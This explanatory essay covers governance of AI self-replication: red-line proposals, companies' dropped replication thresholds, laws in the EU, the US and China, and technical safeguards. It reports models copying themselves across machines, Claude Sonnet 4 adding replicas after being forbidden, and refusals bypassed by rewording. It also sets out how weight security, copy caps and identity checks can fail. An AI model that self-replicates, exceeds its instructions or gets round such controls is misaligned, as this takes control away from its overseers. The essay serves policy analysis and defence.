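In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing went further. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and help. The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model could not get around it by building a successor. The scientists wanted governments to register the most powerful models, and developers to show convincingly that their models would not break this rule. They also presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

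The word "able" makes this a rule about capability. By 2026, Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, had copied itself across a chain of rented machines after a single instruction. A person approved the start of the chain, but the model made the later copies without help. Read literally, the rule would forbid publishing such a model however well it behaved. An article for the World Economic Forum (2025) instead gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, which prohibits an action rather than a capability. A rule of that kind allows ordinary uses of copying, but a regulator may learn of a violation only after the copies exist.

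The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has more than 300 prominent signatories and asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call doesn't mention self-replication. Its organizers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, list it as a possible example in their FAQ, but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line. Participants at their workshops repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk, which included loss of control but did not name replication separately. The organizers hope that a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers will open treaty negotiations, so a binding ban would come later still.

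### The companies' thresholds

AI companies made more specific commitments, stating in advance what they would do if a model reached a given level of ability. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) listed early signs of self-replication as one of two kinds of ability that would require its third safety level, ASL-3. A model would meet this condition if it had a 50% success rate on a set of tasks testing the basic skills for self-replication, with nobody trying to stop it. Anthropic would then have to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal, and would pause training until it had done so.

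Anthropic deliberately set this trigger below the level it feared. It thought a model at ASL-3 would be unlikely to last in the outside world or get past even simple security. It only sketched a fourth level, which would cover models that could replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop them.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction would count as a critical risk, and OpenAI would stop developing it unless safeguards reduced the risk. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a similar threshold for models that could acquire resources and run extra copies of themselves on rented hardware. Experts whom Google DeepMind consulted that year gave 2027 as their median date for AI that could replicate and spread across the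 internet, according to the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

All three companies later removed these thresholds.

| Date | Policy on replication |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic makes early signs of it a trigger for ASL-3 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI makes replication in the wild a reason to stop development |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind makes replication on rented hardware a critical level |
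| October 2024 | Anthropic replaces the trigger with a "checkpoint" |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind drops its level |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves replication to a list of research topics |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy, and the checkpoint goes too |

### Did the rules fall as the capability rose?

*AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, an article on the website Live in the Future, compares Palisade's results with the policy changes and claims that the safeguards were removed in "near-perfect lockstep" with the rise in capability. It dates Anthropic's final removal to February 2026, three months before Palisade published its results.

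The documents show that the companies did drop replication as a trigger, but earlier than the article implies. All three thresholds were gone by April 2025, and Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6%, came out in May, so the companies did not relax their rules while watching that rise. A fairer criticism is that Anthropic did not bring the trigger back afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect two months after Palisade's study, mentions replication only in its list of past changes.

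The checkpoint that Anthropic gave up in February 2026 was much weaker than a trigger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would do more testing and speed up its work on security if a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic chose these tasks because they could be precursors to full replication or to automated AI research.

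Restoring the 2023 trigger would also have a limited effect, because the security that replication would once have required is already in place for another reason. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025 because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, and it says it will maintain or improve them. The more serious loss is at the next level up, where Anthropic now has no rule for a model that survives and replicates indefinitely. It sketched such a model in 2023 but never turned the sketch into a firm threshold.

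### The companies' reasons

Anthropic explained in 2024 that it had chosen the original trigger so that some threshold would be in place while it worked out the threats. It had since concluded that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not require ASL-3. That conclusion is reasonable for a trigger set low on purpose, but it is not an argument against a higher one.

Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite were not specific to replication. In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It added in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

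The current policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns automated research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic long-term effects. It might cover a model that secretly copied itself within Anthropic, but it would not cover a small model spreading among television boxes, because nobody relies on that model.

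OpenAI gave a more specific reason for no longer tracking replication closely. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves close tracking for abilities whose harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI judged that its account of how replication would cause such harm was not yet mature. It still lists replication as a possible source of severe harm and may track it closely again. Its definition of replication as a research topic excludes abilities that it tracks elsewhere, so a model that spread by breaking into well-defended computers could still reach OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity, at which development has to stop.

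The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company should not defend only against dangers it can describe in detail, especially when the danger is replication. OpenAI's own 2023 framework supports his objection. It based the threshold on the difficulty of control, which doesn't depend on what harm the copies do. Any other fault in a model is worse if nobody can switch the model off. But OpenAI has a point about measurement, since a threshold is of little use if no test can show when a model has crossed it.

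### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to naming replication in law. A recital of its AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks of general-purpose AI. The EU's 2025 code of practice lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, a risk that signatories developing the most capable models must assess. Signing is voluntary, and neither text bans replication.

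California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. Developers must also report serious incidents, but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The law doesn't mention self-replication. If a model copied itself to another company's server and hurt nobody, its developer might have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

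New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't mention replication either. It takes a similar approach to California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Some commentators have linked Palisade's study to the draft rules on AI agents that China's Cyberspace Administration published at about the same time, in May 2026. The best-known provision gives users the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to have the final say over them. This would apply to an agent's decision to copy itself just as it would to any other decision. TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, named self-replication in a 2024 safety framework as one way in which people might lose control of AI, but the framework is guidance, not law. MIRI's *Promising Signals on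 AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a later TC260 warning, which concerns AI that improves itself rather than AI that copies itself.

The American laws also miss small models. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token of text, so a model with 27 billion weights would reach the limit only after

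10²⁶ / (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is about 600 trillion tokens, far more than any developer is known to have used for a model of this size. The model that completed Palisade's four-machine chain is therefore almost certainly exempt.

Live in the Future proposes that governments require developers to publish the results of replication tests for every model above a set size, with independent checks. This would be much easier to enforce than a ban and would give regulators early warning. But the threshold would have to be low enough to include the models that can spread most easily.

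### Safeguards that depend on who controls the model

Protecting the weights is the main defence against the escape or theft of a closed model. Anthropic (2026) lists measures that it planned in 2024, such as requiring more than one person to approve access, granting access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. A company can also limit how fast data leaves its network, which gives security staff more time to notice a transfer. Sending five trillion one-byte weights takes about 11 hours at one gigabit per second and 46 days at 10 megabits per second.

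Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, and an AI agent that works inside the company all day is in a similar position. Anthropic now plans to record all its critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. These measures don't help with open-weight models, because anyone can already download the weights.

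Limits on what agents may launch address a more ordinary danger, an agent that makes too many copies while trying to do its job. In the cluster tests, Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding replicas after the researchers had forbidden it. A cap built into the cluster's software would have stopped it whether or not it followed instructions. Live in the Future recommends human approval for any command that starts a process, transfers a file or opens a network connection. This is safer in theory, but an agent may issue hundreds of such commands a day, and people who have to approve them all will soon stop reading them. A cap on the number of copies interrupts people less. Both measures work with open-weight models if the operator chooses to use them, but a criminal who runs the model can leave them out.

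Developers can also train models to refuse to copy themselves. This is the only measure here that acts directly on propensity, and it could prevent both unprompted copying and casual misuse. It is incomplete even for closed models, since rewording the request got around some refusals in Palisade's tests, and it is weaker still for open-weight models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that further training could "almost certainly" remove such safeguards for less than 1% of the original training cost. It added that if a company released a dangerous model's weights, the model might never be able to pass a safety test, because the test would have to allow for such changes.

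### Safeguards that act on the computers

Other measures target the hardware that copies need, so they apply equally to open and closed models. Companies that rent out chips can check their customers' identities. This addresses the agents in METR's scenario, which earn money and spend it on computing. In AISI's tests of early 2025, identity checks were the only part of renting a computer that the models always failed. An agent could still use a stolen account or pay a person to open one, and a criminal who passes the check can run any model. Identity checks also don't stop copies that break into computers instead of renting them.

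Securing household devices addresses that gap, because a worm that can't get into a television box can't use it, whichever AI model it carries. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to deal with security flaws in connected products. But millions of cheap devices are already in people's homes, and many will never receive an update.

### Treating models like genetic material

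The measures so far are meant to stop copies from spreading. Müller and colleagues also want to prevent harmful evolution among the copies. They propose that people restrict replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and change the selection pressures so that they no longer favor deception and loss of control.

Gating replication means that no system could start a copy without permission from outside. If the worry is evolution, it might be enough to require approval only for changed copies and allow any number of identical ones, since exact copies don't evolve, as Hintze's frozen populations showed. Software can check whether a copy has changed by comparing a digital fingerprint of its weights and instructions with that of the approved version. A swarm of identical copies could still do damage. The approval rule would also hinder agents that learn on the job, because their notes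 change constantly and are part of what makes them useful.

Regulators might treat model variants as genetic material and borrow the screening used in biology. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence is dangerous. Websites that host models could similarly record which model each variant descends from and test the variant before offering it for download. This would cover a large share of open-weight models, since most people get them from a few sites. But DNA synthesis requires special equipment or a supplier, while anyone with a suitable computer can alter a model and send the file directly to someone else.

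Changing selection pressures is easiest for a company with closed models. It can, for example, stop training on ratings that reward flattery and retire versions that deceive people. Nobody has that kind of influence over the thousands of people who modify open-weight models, though hosting sites could decline to promote the worst versions. The main pressure on any escaped copies would come from attempts to remove them, so the survivors would tend to be the hardest to find.
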